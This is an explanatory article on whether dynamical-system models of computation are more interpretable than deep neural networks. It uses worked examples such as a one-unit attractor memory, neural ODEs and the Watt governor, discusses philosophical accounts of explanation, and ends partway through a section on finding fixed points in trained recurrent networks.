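# Are dynamical-system models of computation more interpretable than deep neural networks?

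## What is a dynamical-system model of computation?

A dynamical system is anything whose current state and rule of change determine what it does next, such as a swinging pendulum or an epidemic. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning build models of computation as dynamical systems, and some think these models are easier to understand than deep neural networks, the many-layered trained networks behind most current AI systems.

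*Engineered Ordinary Differential Equations as Classification Algorithm (EODECA)* (Marino, Buffoni and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier built from differential equations, with a separate resting state for each class of image. It calls mechanistic interpretability (the ability to work out from a model's internals which algorithm it runs) "an intrinsic feature" of the design. *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025) makes a weaker claim. It contrasts opaque neural networks with system-dynamics models, which are hand-written equations for how quantities influence one another and which people have long valued for their transparency. A single artificial neuron is enough to explain most of the terms needed to assess these claims.

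### A unit that remembers one bit

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the current input, determines what happens next, regardless of the system's earlier history. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines state in much the same way for neural models of every kind. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. The state of a network of 100 units might consist of 100 numbers, one activity level for each unit. The state space is the set of all possible states. The vector field is the rule that gives the direction and speed of change at every state. A trajectory is the path the system follows from a given starting state.

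Take one unit whose activity $x$ obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(2x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $x$ changes. The $-x$ on the right pulls the activity back towards zero, and $\tanh(2x)$ is the unit's own output, fed back to it through a connection of strength 2. The function tanh is S-shaped and maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Nothing else acts on the unit for now.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, which here means any $x$ with $x = \tanh(2x)$. The only solutions are 0 and about ±0.96. In practice, the unit stays at a fixed point only if small nudges away from it shrink, and the derivative of the right-hand side determines whether they do. This derivative is $-1 + 2(1 - \tanh^2(2x))$, which simplifies to $1 - 2x^2$ at a fixed point. At 0 it equals +1, so a small nudge grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, and the fixed point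 is unstable. At ±0.96 it is about −0.83, so a nudge shrinks to about 44% of its size in the same time, and these two fixed points are stable.

A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, which is a set of states that nearby trajectories move towards. An attractor's basin of attraction contains all the starting states that end there. In this example, every positive starting state ends at 0.96 and every negative one at −0.96, and the unstable fixed point at 0 separates the two basins. A phase portrait shows a system's fixed points, attractors, basins and trajectories. For this unit, it is a line with the three fixed points marked and an arrow in each gap to show which way the state moves.

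The unit is a one-bit memory, with the sign of $x$ as the bit. An input $u$ added to the right-hand side can change the bit. Suppose the unit rests at 0.96. Between 0 and 0.96, the upward pull peaks at about 0.27, near $x = 0.44$, so a steady input of −0.2 only lowers the resting state, and the unit returns to 0.96 once the input ends. An input of −0.5 is stronger than the pull. If it lasts long enough to carry $x$ below zero, the unit settles at −0.96 once the input ends and stays there.

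If the feedback connection has strength 1 or less, the only fixed point is 0 and the unit cannot retain its input. *Fixed Point Attractor Theory Bridges Structure and Function*, a modelling study of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, describes how the fixed points of a one-neuron circuit change in the same way. As the connection strengthens, their number rises from one to three, and the middle one is unstable. According to the study, this instability is probably why certain neurons of the worm show two lasting states and not three. Chen and Miller (2020), in *Attractor-state itinerancy in neural circuits with synaptic depression*, model memory retrieval with networks of neuron populations, each of which has two stable firing rates because it excites itself strongly.

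With more than one unit, the single derivative becomes a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how strongly a small change in unit $j$ alters the rate of change of unit $i$. The eigenvalues of this matrix act as growth rates along directions in the state space. If all of them have negative real parts, the fixed point is stable. If some real parts are positive and others negative, trajectories approach along some directions and leave along others. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction in which small displacements neither grow nor shrink. A continuous line of such fixed points can form a line attractor, which stores a graded quantity, whereas the single unit stores only a bit. Attractors can also be cycles or the tangled sets of chaotic systems. *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* (Miller, 2016) reviews these types for biologists and warns that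 sparse recordings may be consistent with several of them.

### The same unit in discrete steps

Most neural networks, like the computers that run them, change in steps. The rule then gives the next state directly, $x_{n+1} = G(x_n)$, and a fixed point is a state with $x = G(x)$. The stability test changes too. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives it by writing the state as the fixed point plus a small error. To a first approximation, each step multiplies the error by the Jacobian of the update. The error dies out if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size (inside the unit circle in the complex plane) and grows if any of them is larger than 1. A derivative of +0.5 therefore means growth in a differential equation but decay in a stepwise update.

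To turn the one-unit memory into steps, one can use Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation. It treats the rate of change as constant over a short interval $\delta$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \delta\,(-x_n + \tanh(2x_n)) = (1-\delta)\,x_n + \delta \tanh(2x_n).$$

The right-hand form is also a familiar recurrent-network update. Jalan and colleagues use its many-unit version, with an input term added, for reservoir computers, and they call $\delta$ the leakage rate. Reservoir computers are recurrent networks whose random internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights.

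The fixed points of the stepwise unit are 0 and ±0.96 for any step size $\delta$. Their multipliers are $1 + \delta$ at zero and about $1 - 0.83\delta$ at the other two. With $\delta = 0.1$, these are 1.1 and 0.92, and the memory works as before. Once $\delta$ exceeds about 2.4, the multiplier at ±0.96 falls below −1 and those points become unstable. With $\delta = 2.5$, a unit that starts at 2 overshoots to −0.5 and ends up alternating between about −0.72 and −1.15. Under the differential equation, a unit with the same start settles at 0.96. The two versions therefore have the same fixed points but can store different bits from the same start. That step size is extreme, but the same issue arises whenever someone interprets a layered network as a differential equation.

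### Three models side by side

Three kinds of model recur in this debate. In the equations below, $x$ is the state, $u$ an outside input and $\theta$ the trained weights.

| Model | Equation | What the index counts |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t; \theta)$ | steps in a sequence |
| Residual network | $x_{l+1} = x_l + f(x_l; \theta_l)$ | layers |
| Neural ODE | $\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, t; \theta)$ | continuous time |

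A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same update as inputs arrive, such as the words of a sentence. A residual network is a deep network in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and the input is the starting state $x_0$. A neural ODE is an ordinary differential equation (ODE) whose vector field comes from a trained neural network, and a numerical solver computes the final state.

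The link between the residual network and the neural ODE takes one line. Euler's method applied to the neural ODE gives

$$x(t+\delta) \approx x(t) + \delta f(x(t), t; \theta),$$

and if the factor $\delta$ is absorbed into $f$, this is the residual layer. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) goes the other way, dividing the change from layer to layer by a step size and obtaining a differential equation as the step shrinks. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, then dropped the fixed layers and trained the differential equation itself. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits they replaced six residual blocks with one call to a solver, and the test error barely moved, from 0.41% to 0.42%, with about a third of the parameters. They also remark that it is unclear what the "depth" of such a model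 would be, since the solver decides how often to evaluate the vector field.

Not every deep residual network approximates a differential equation. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) bounded the gap between a residual network's states and the solution of a matching neural ODE. The bound shrinks as the number of layers $N$ grows only if the layers' rules change gradually with depth, which the architecture does not guarantee. In one of their counterexamples, the weight alternates between +1 and −1 from layer to layer, and each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by $N$. Every layer therefore adds $1/N$, and the network adds 1 in total. Joining the weights by straight lines gives a continuous rule in which the weight passes through zero between layers. The average of its square is then 1/3, so the differential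 equation adds only 1/3. The gap is 2/3 regardless of the number of layers.

Interpolating what the layers add instead of their weights would close the gap in this case, so there isn't a unique differential equation to compare the network with. However, Sander and colleagues proved that for residual networks with linear layers, training preserves gradual change across depth if the weights start close together and the initial error is small. The network then approaches a neural ODE at a rate of $1/N$. Whether trained neural ODEs behave as continuous systems is a separate empirical question.

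### What the shared form leaves out

Al Mubasher and Awad class residual networks as "static" because they keep no internal state from one input to the next. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the same networks as dynamical systems, with layers as time steps. Both usages are coherent, because time runs across inputs in the first and across layers in the second. But the shared notation hides such differences, which matter a good deal for analysis.

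Describing a network by its fixed points assumes that the same rule applies at every step. This is true of a recurrent network, except that its input changes. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) handles this by setting the input to zero before searching for fixed points. An ordinary residual network has separate weights in each layer, so layer 4 may greatly change a state that layer 3 leaves unchanged, in which case that state is not a fixed point of the network. The same problem arises in a neural ODE whose vector field depends explicitly on time. For their time-series model, Chen and colleagues chose a vector field that does not change with time, so any single state determines the whole trajectory.

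The state space has to stay the same as well. Chemnitz and colleagues write a plain layered network as $x_{l+1} = f_l(x_l; \theta_l)$, where each layer may have its own rule and its own width. If one layer has 500 units and the next has 200, no state can equal its successor, so there are no fixed points. Residual networks and neural ODEs keep the width constant. In a neural ODE with a well-behaved vector field, however, two trajectories can never meet. Kuntz, in *DeepNets*, illustrates this restriction with the function $x \mapsto x^2$, which no such one-dimensional equation can compute because it would have to send both $x$ and $-x$ to the same value. For the same reason, the one-unit memory keeps its bit, since a positive state cannot get past 0 without an input. A network that updates in discrete steps can jump past 0, and Sander and colleagues show a 300-layer residual network whose trajectories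 cross.

Models also differ in when the computation stops. Some run until the state settles, and the resting state is the answer. Hopfield networks, which recall stored patterns, are the classic example. A residual network stops after its last layer and a neural ODE stops at a preset time, whether or not the state has settled. If the one-unit memory starts at 0.1 and we read it after one unit of time, its state is about 0.25, far from its attractor. A phase portrait of this system would be correct but would explain rather little about that value, because the output of a model read before it settles depends more on the path than on the attractor.

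### A way of describing and a way of parameterising

A dynamical-system model describes computation as states that change according to a rule. A neural network is one way to specify that rule, using layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions whose weights come from training. Many models are both dynamical systems and neural networks.

*On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2022) uses the SIR model of epidemics as an example of a dynamical system. Its state is three numbers, the susceptible, infected and removed shares of a population. Its vector field has two parameters, one for infectivity and one for the rate at which people recover or die. One can fit these parameters to data by gradient descent, exactly as one trains a neural ODE. If a neural network replaces the theoretically derived vector field, the fitting procedure stays the same and the model is still a dynamical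 system. But nobody can say what a typical weight in the network means, whereas an epidemiologist can explain every term of the SIR equations. The SIR model therefore can't be interpretable because it is a dynamical system.

Researchers also analyse trained neural networks as dynamical systems. Maheswaranathan and Williams (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used fixed points to study trained recurrent networks, which people often treat as black boxes. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) takes a control-engineering approach to a trained feed-forward network, gathering its hidden activations into one state vector and linearising around an operating point. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies dynamical analysis to vision transformers, a type of image model.

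Comparing "dynamical systems" with "neural networks" would therefore put many of the same models on both sides. A fair comparison is between kinds of structure (how many numbers make up the state, whether the same rule applies at every step, and whether that rule's terms have a meaning) and between kinds of analysis. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) does this by comparing models of brain activity built on recurrent networks with models built on neural ODEs, both of which are trained networks as well as dynamical systems. The comparison should also account for size. The phase portrait of one unit fits on a line, but Chemnitz and colleagues, who favour the dynamical view, concede that networks in practice are usually so high-dimensional and so varied in their parts that someone has to reduce them before analysing them.

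## What does it mean to call such a model interpretable?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that many papers declare a class of models interpretable without saying what the word means. He concluded that it covers several distinct ideas and that claims about it may have a "quasi-scientific character". His main target was the claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not, but the complaint applies just as well to the "intrinsic" interpretability of EODECA. In the debate over dynamical-system models, the word has at least six senses:

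1. The equations are short enough to read. Prokop and Gelens (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, review methods that infer equations from measurements. They find that a symbolic form often makes a model easier to interpret.
2. The state variables have known meanings. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, holds that interpretability is entirely a matter of connecting a model's internal quantities to things outside it.
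3. Someone can analyse the phase portrait. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, call this "dynamical interpretability". They study trajectories, fixed points and basins, and don't try to account for every neuron or weight.
4. The state space is small enough to plot. Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, consider a neural ODE interpretable if it has "a representation of computation that we can identify in the low-dimensional dynamics". One benefit they claim for small models is that people can look at the attractors directly.
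5. Someone can predict or guarantee the behaviour. Lipton counts a proof that training will converge as a kind of transparency. For a running model, the matching demand is a proof about its motion, for example that every trajectory ends at an attractor.
6. The model reveals how the system behind its data works. Prokop and Gelens want to learn which variables influence which, and Kim and colleagues hope that small neural ODEs will expose the dynamics that underlie a dataset.

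A model can be interpretable in one of these senses and opaque in another. Pacifico and colleagues call one of their classifiers "directly interpretable" because its state has only two dimensions and they can draw the boundary between the classes. But 300 hidden units compute its vector field, so the equation for that field is too complicated for anyone to read.

### The one-bit memory, sense by sense

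The one-unit memory does well on most of the list. Its equation, $dx/dt = -x + \tanh(2x) + u$, is short and has one adjustable number, the connection strength of 2. Its state space is a line, so the phase portrait without input is easy to draw in full.

One can also prove where every trajectory ends when there is no input. Define

$$V(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\cosh(2x).$$

The slope of $V$ is $x - \tanh(2x)$, which is the rate of change of $x$ with its sign reversed. Along any trajectory, therefore,

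$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -\left(x - \tanh(2x)\right)^2 \le 0,$$

and $V$ keeps falling until the state reaches a fixed point. A quantity that behaves like this is a Lyapunov function. It works like a landscape on which the state can only move downhill, in this case with valleys at ±0.96, each about 0.16 below the ridge at 0. There is a guarantee about inputs too. If the unit starts at 0.96 and the input never falls below −0.26, the downward push is always weaker than the unit's peak upward pull of about 0.27, so the bit survives however the input fluctuates.

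The equation does not specify what the state means. The sign of $x$ is a bit because someone decided to read it as one. The same equation could describe a unit that records whether a door is open or one that records whether a patient has a fever. To find out which, one would have to look at where the input comes from and what uses the output, and neither is part of the model.

Nobody fitted this model to data, so it can't yet reveal how anything works. But suppose a researcher records a neuron with two lasting activity levels and the equation fits perfectly. The neuron may still have no connection to itself. Take two units that inhibit each other with strength 2:

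$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = -y_1 + \tanh(-2y_2), \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = -y_2 + \tanh(-2y_1).$$

If the two units start at opposite values, they stay opposite, so $y_2 = -y_1$ and the left equation becomes $dy_1/dt = -y_1 + \tanh(2y_1)$. A recording of $y_1$ alone would match the one-unit memory exactly, even though this circuit stores its bit through mutual inhibition and has no self-excitation. Silencing the other unit would reveal the difference, because $y_1$ would then decay to zero.

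### Transparency, features and circuits

Lipton's scheme covers part of this list. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily showing how it works. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected an answer, is a post-hoc explanation. He divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

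A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. This is close to having equations short enough to read, but running time also matters. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be huge even though each answer requires only a short path from root to leaf. Dynamical models often have the opposite problem, a short rule that has to run for many steps. Using Euler's method with a step size of 0.1, a person would need about 70 steps to follow the one-unit memory from 0.1 to within 1% of its resting state. That is tedious but possible by hand. It would be impractical with a few hundred units, even though the rule would look the same in matrix notation.

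Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, so it corresponds to variables with known meanings. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too readily. For instance, a linear model can associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The coefficients of a fitted differential equation can have the same problem. Prokop and Gelens caution that regression methods cannot by themselves establish whether the data include all the relevant state variables. If a variable is missing, the remaining terms may absorb its influence and still look meaningful.

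Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton says that deep learning lacks such guarantees, and recurrent networks and neural ODEs usually lack them too, because people train them with similar methods. A guarantee about how a trained model's state changes over time is separate, and may hold even if nobody understands why training produced that model.

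None of the three kinds corresponds to analysing a phase portrait, which can describe a whole model's behaviour without anyone following its individual calculations. Lipton also argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough example of any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network. That argument does apply to dynamical systems. If an SIR model with three variables is easy to interpret, that is little evidence that a similar model with separate groups for every age, district and occupation will be too.

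Researchers who study deep networks mostly use a different account, based on features and circuits. A feature is a meaningful quantity that the network's activations encode, such as the presence of a vertical edge, and a circuit is the set of connections that computes with features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that people use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents. It recommends the philosophers' terms, "vehicle" for the internal thing and "content" for what it represents. In the one-unit memory, the vehicle is the sign of $x$ and the content might be that the door is open.

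A phase portrait can identify good candidates for vehicles, such as a pair of attractors or a position along a line of fixed points. It also shows why they persist and what it takes to change them, but not what they represent. A feature label can specify that a unit represents an open door, but it doesn't explain how the unit still holds that information a minute after the signal has gone.

We may also be wrong to expect one correct account. Some researchers break a deep network's activity into features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation pattern as a combination of a few components. The same network yields more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues don't think this variation has to be a failure. They argue that people should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and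 intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, a phase portrait and a circuit diagram of the same network could both be good explanations.

### The case for inherent interpretability

The claim that dynamical-system models are interpretable by nature rests on several premises, and they don't all support the same sense of the word.

A dynamical-system model reuses a single rule throughout its computation. Pacifico and colleagues cite this, together with the unchanging state space, as an advantage of neural ODEs over ordinary feed-forward networks. Phase-portrait analysis depends on both properties, but a reused rule isn't necessarily short. If a recurrent network has the same total number of weights as a 50-layer network, its analyst has one rule to understand instead of 50, but that rule is 50 times as long.

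The mathematics of dynamical systems is also mature. It includes stability tests, Lyapunov functions and bifurcation theory, which studies how attractors change as a parameter varies. These tools help with phase portraits and guarantees, but how much they help depends on the model. The one-unit memory has a Lyapunov function because it has one dimension and no changing input. Hopfield networks have one if their connections are symmetric. Pacifico and colleagues don't impose symmetry on their classifier, and they acknowledge that it may have no Lyapunov function. They also say that their approach does not make the system "automatically transparent".

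Having few state variables mainly makes a model easier to plot. Mapping its basins of attraction by brute force, with ten starting values per variable, takes 100 simulations for two variables, a million for six and $10^{100}$ for a hundred. Kim and colleagues accept that the high-dimensional dynamics of recurrent networks remain hard to interpret, which is partly why they turn to neural ODEs, whose vector fields can be complex enough to perform the same tasks with fewer state variables. This makes trajectories easier to look at, but it moves much of the complexity from the state into the formula for the vector field, which may make the formula harder to understand.

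Some designers build in convergence by choosing in advance where the state should come to rest. This helps predict the model's behavior, but only where the design guarantees it. In the classifier of Pacifico and colleagues, the chosen fixed points exist for any values of the trained weights, but their stability depends on training. Even guaranteed convergence wouldn't ensure correct answers, because a classifier could converge on every image and still send them all to the resting state for "cat".

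The remaining premise is that the variables have physical names, like the infected share of a population in the SIR model. These names tell readers what the variables represent and, if the equations are right, help them understand the real system. This benefit has little to do with the model being dynamical. Prokop and Gelens give rough ratings for the interpretability of many methods. Classical ordinary differential equations get the top mark, and a popular method that selects a few equation terms from a library of candidates gets a middling one. Recurrent networks get the lowest mark, the same as feed-forward networks. All of these except the feed-forward networks are dynamical systems in the ordinary sense. The ratings are the reviewers' own judgement, informed by published comparisons, but they are evidence against the idea that dynamical form alone makes a model interpretable. Prokop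 and Gelens also say that a sparse equation fitted to noisy, high-dimensional data with badly chosen terms may make no sense, and that suitable constraints can make a neural network interpretable.

Only the reused rule, among these premises, comes close to being part of the mathematical form, and residual networks do not reuse a rule. The other premises describe optional design choices. A deep network can also have few units per layer or named intermediate variables, so the case for dynamical models must rest on the empirical claim that these choices are easier to make in them.

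### Does describing the motion explain the computation?

Philosophers of cognitive science had a version of this argument long before neural ODEs existed. Their favourite example is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens. If $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and $\omega$ the speed of the engine, then

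$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt},$$

where $n$ is the gear ratio, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ a measure of friction. At a steady speed high enough to lift them, the arms come to rest where $\cos\theta = g/(l n^2\omega^2)$, so a faster engine holds them higher.

Tim van Gelder's 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* contrasted this governor with a digital controller that would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor does not follow these steps. Its speed and angle influence each other continuously, and van Gelder thought it a mistake to say that the angle represents the speed. As the psychologist François Tonneau summarises it, he concluded that cognition is more like a dynamical system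 without representations than like a digital computer. If this is right, a description of the motion may be the whole explanation, and searching for the meaning of each internal state may be misguided.

William Bechtel disputed the example in a 1998 paper, arguing that the angle does stand in for the speed because the valve uses it to regulate the engine. The resting formula gives him some support, because each resting angle corresponds to exactly one speed. Van Gelder argued that this correspondence holds only at equilibrium and fails while the speed is changing, which is when the governor has to act. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post whose author had praised van Gelder's argument for years, concedes that Bechtel may have a point. The dispute matters for interpretability because both philosophers accept the same equation and can agree on every trajectory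 of the governor, yet still disagree about whether its state represents anything.

The governor is also an unusually favourable example for the dynamical view, because each term in its equation corresponds to an identifiable physical cause. Many dynamical models lack this link. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argued in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and its mathematical dependencies plausibly correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. On their view, a model that doesn't meet this requirement only describes the phenomenon.

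One of their test cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which describes people moving both index fingers rhythmically. Its state is the phase difference $\phi$ between the fingers, and in its basic form

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi,$$

with positive $a$ and $b$. The fingers can move in step ($\phi = 0$) or alternate ($\phi = \pi$). The derivative of the right-hand side is $-a - 4b$ at 0, so moving in step is always stable. At $\pi$ it is $a - 4b$, so alternation is stable only while $b/a$ exceeds 1/4. In the model this ratio falls as the movement gets faster, and people who start by alternating do indeed switch to moving in step when they speed up.

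This model does very well by most of the standards listed above. The equation is short, the state has a clear meaning, the phase portrait fits on a circle, and the model predicts the switch. But none of its terms corresponds to a muscle, a neuron or a pathway, so Kaplan and Craver think it describes the phenomenon without explaining it. They don't accept successful prediction as a substitute for explanation. According to a summary by Ross, they also hold that a model explains more as it includes more relevant details of the mechanism.

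Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replied with a model that she believes their framework cannot accommodate. Many types of neuron start to fire at a very low rate when the input passes a threshold, although their ion channels differ. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of these neurons to one canonical model, in which the state is a position on a circle. Below the threshold, the circle has a stable and an unstable fixed point. As the input grows, these points meet and disappear, and the state then travels around the circle, with one spike per lap. Just above the threshold, the state moves very slowly past the place where the points met, so the firing rate starts near zero. The canonical model deliberately leaves out the ion channels. Reducing the detailed models to it shows that the differences in ion channels don't matter, which explains why such different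 neurons behave alike. Ross classes this as what the philosopher Robert Batterman calls a minimal model explanation.

*Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), by Mazviita Chirimuuta, raises a related difficulty. Neuroscientists find some operations, such as dividing one neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours, in many different circuits, and model them without reference to the biophysics. Chirimuuta argues that such models can pass a common test of explanation, answering questions about what would happen if things were different, without satisfying the mapping requirement.

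The two sides look less opposed in the case of the two units that inhibit each other, because whether a dynamical model explains something depends partly on the question. The one-unit equation fits a recording of either unit, but its self-excitation corresponds to no connection in the circuit. As Kaplan and Craver would predict, the equation therefore gives the wrong answer about how this circuit stores its bit, or which connection to cut to erase it. But the same one-dimensional equation is a good answer to why a self-exciting unit and a mutually inhibiting pair both store a bit, because it contains just what the two have in common.

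The mapping requirement is in one respect easier to satisfy for a trained artificial network, because the researcher has the exact rule that produces the behaviour and can derive the phase portrait from it, whereas a neuroscientist has to guess the rule from recordings. The researcher can also move the state across a basin boundary and check whether the output changes as predicted, which is the kind of intervention Williams and colleagues expect a mechanistic explanation to support. The requirement becomes harder to satisfy again when the researcher replaces the network with a smaller model, or fits a network to a brain and treats the network's parts as a guide to the brain's parts.

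### Labels that the mathematics does not use

Wentworth's argument begins with a small causal diagram. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use the labels, so the same diagram could be about sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both of these affecting sleep quality, and sleep quality affecting the next day's productivity. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the model stays the same but loses most of its apparent clarity.

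To interpret the unlabelled diagram, one would have to work out what each node tracks in the world. Wentworth considers this the same problem researchers face when they ask whether a neuron in a deep network detects trees. A label doesn't solve it, since a node called "tree" may not track trees. He even suggests that deep networks have an advantage here, because their nodes have no names that could give people a false sense of understanding.

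He was writing about logic, probability and causal models, so applying the argument to dynamical systems is an inference. The SIR model is a convenient test:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta SI, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta SI - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

If $S$ is the people who haven't heard a rumour, $I$ those who are spreading it and $R$ those who have lost interest, the same equations describe gossip, so only the names made the model about an epidemic. Whatever $I$ stands for, it grows while $S$ is above $\gamma/\beta$, shrinks when $S$ is below that level, and eventually dies out. The equations are as short as before and the phase portrait is identical. Wentworth's objection therefore doesn't count against the claim that someone can read, plot or analyse a dynamical model, or prove things about it. It does count against the claim that the model's variables have known meanings,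 and against any claim to have found how a real epidemic works that relies on the variables' names.

Wentworth could answer that what survives is convenient mathematics, not interpretability, since he uses that word only for a model's connection to the world. This dispute is partly about terminology, but it has practical consequences. An engineer doesn't need labels to determine whether a controller will settle after a disturbance, but a doctor does need them to understand a diagnostic model's conclusion about a patient.

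In the comments on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, one reader agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong, because the number of unlabelled parameters matters. This reader considered a probabilistic program that solves a problem with 5 parameters obviously more interpretable than a deep network that needs 5,000, but thought hardly anyone could interpret either if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion. Another reader doubted that such large differences are common, and expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as deep networks. This reader thought a much smaller model suffices only when people already understand the process well or when the data are too noisy to reveal anything more. The same two conditions could explain the size of small dynamical models, though nobody in the exchange discusses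 dynamical models.

Another objection concerns how a model's parts are made. Engineers can build or train each part for a job that people have defined, such as finding the lane boundaries for a driving system, or they can optimise the whole system end to end for its final performance. The commenter who raised this thought that a system with separately defined parts can grow larger before it goes badly wrong, though it might perform considerably worse. Someone replied that there is a difference in degree, but that for both kinds of system most of the difficulty lies in relating the internals to the world. Someone else emphasised the word "learning". A person who assigned a meaning to every neuron and set the weights by hand would have an interpretable neural network, but deep learning doesn't work this way.

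This last distinction also applies to dynamical models. People defined each part of the SIR model, whereas end-to-end training produces the parts of a neural ODE. Classifiers with planted attractors are a mixed case. The designer decides which resting state stands for which class, and training then pushes the examples of that class towards it. The label on such an attractor helps to determine what the model learns, so it isn't decorative in Wentworth's sense. But it applies only to the end of the trajectory, and the states along the way are as unlabelled as those of any other network.

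Some commenters argued that knowing a model's structure is valuable even without understanding its content. One said it would be great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a large network of probabilities, even if the probabilities remained obscure, and that people who use such an algorithm directly already have that knowledge. The dynamical counterpart would be a model whose builder knows from the start that it computes by settling into attractors. The value of this knowledge depends on how much of the difficulty of understanding the model lies in the algorithm and how much in the content it works on.

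The commenter gwern was gloomier: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." A researcher in probabilistic programming objected that people have built large symbolic models that are both interpretable and useful, citing examples that included GLEAMviz, a simulator of global epidemics. GLEAMviz is a dynamical model far bigger than SIR, but people can understand it one part at a time because it was written by people. The researcher admitted, however, that methods for writing such programs automatically are still at an early stage. The commenter who had brought up parameter counts expected these programs to become unreadable once they had to cover the whole world and not just handwritten characters.

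*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a later essay on the same question, attributes the difficulty of interpreting a network more to the domain it learns from than to its matrices, and cites small trained networks that researchers have fully reverse-engineered. This complicates any comparison between a dynamical model that remembers a few bits and a language model trained on much of the internet, because they differ in subject matter and size as well as form. A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same task.

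## What can be read from the fixed points of a trained recurrent network?

A trained recurrent network is hard to understand from its equations, since a network of only 100 units can have tens of thousands of weights. But the network applies the same rule at every step, so it can have fixed points. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a way to find these points and use them to work out how a network solves its task. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) state the hypothesis behind the method, which is that linear approximations around a trained network's fixed points describe its mechanisms well. This is not guaranteed to be true of a given network, but the method has worked often enough that such studies are the strongest evidence that people can understand a trained network through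 its dynamics.

### From weights to a phase portrait

The method starts by measuring how far the network moves when left alone. For a network with $N$ units and the update $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t)$, define

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert x - F(x, 0)\rVert^2.$$

The quantity $q$ is the squared change of state over one step without input, averaged over the units, and it equals zero only at a fixed point. To find fixed points, researchers freeze the weights and adjust the state until $q$ stops falling, repeating the search from many starting states. Maheswaranathan and Williams started from states their trained networks had visited on real examples, so that the search would find points relevant to the task. They accepted any point with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, where a typical unit changes by no more than about 0.0001 per step.

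Some searches end at a slow point, where $q$ has a local minimum slightly above zero. The one-unit memory has a slow point if we search with a steady input of −0.3 instead of zero. This input is just strong enough to overcome the unit's upward pull, so the upper fixed point disappears. But near $x = 0.44$, the stepwise unit with $\delta = 0.1$ moves by only about 0.003 per step. A network can use a slow point as temporary memory, although the state eventually drifts away.

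Around each fixed or slow point, the researcher then replaces the network with a linear approximation. If $\Delta x$ is the displacement from the point, then

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta x_t + J_{\text{inp}}\,u_t,$$

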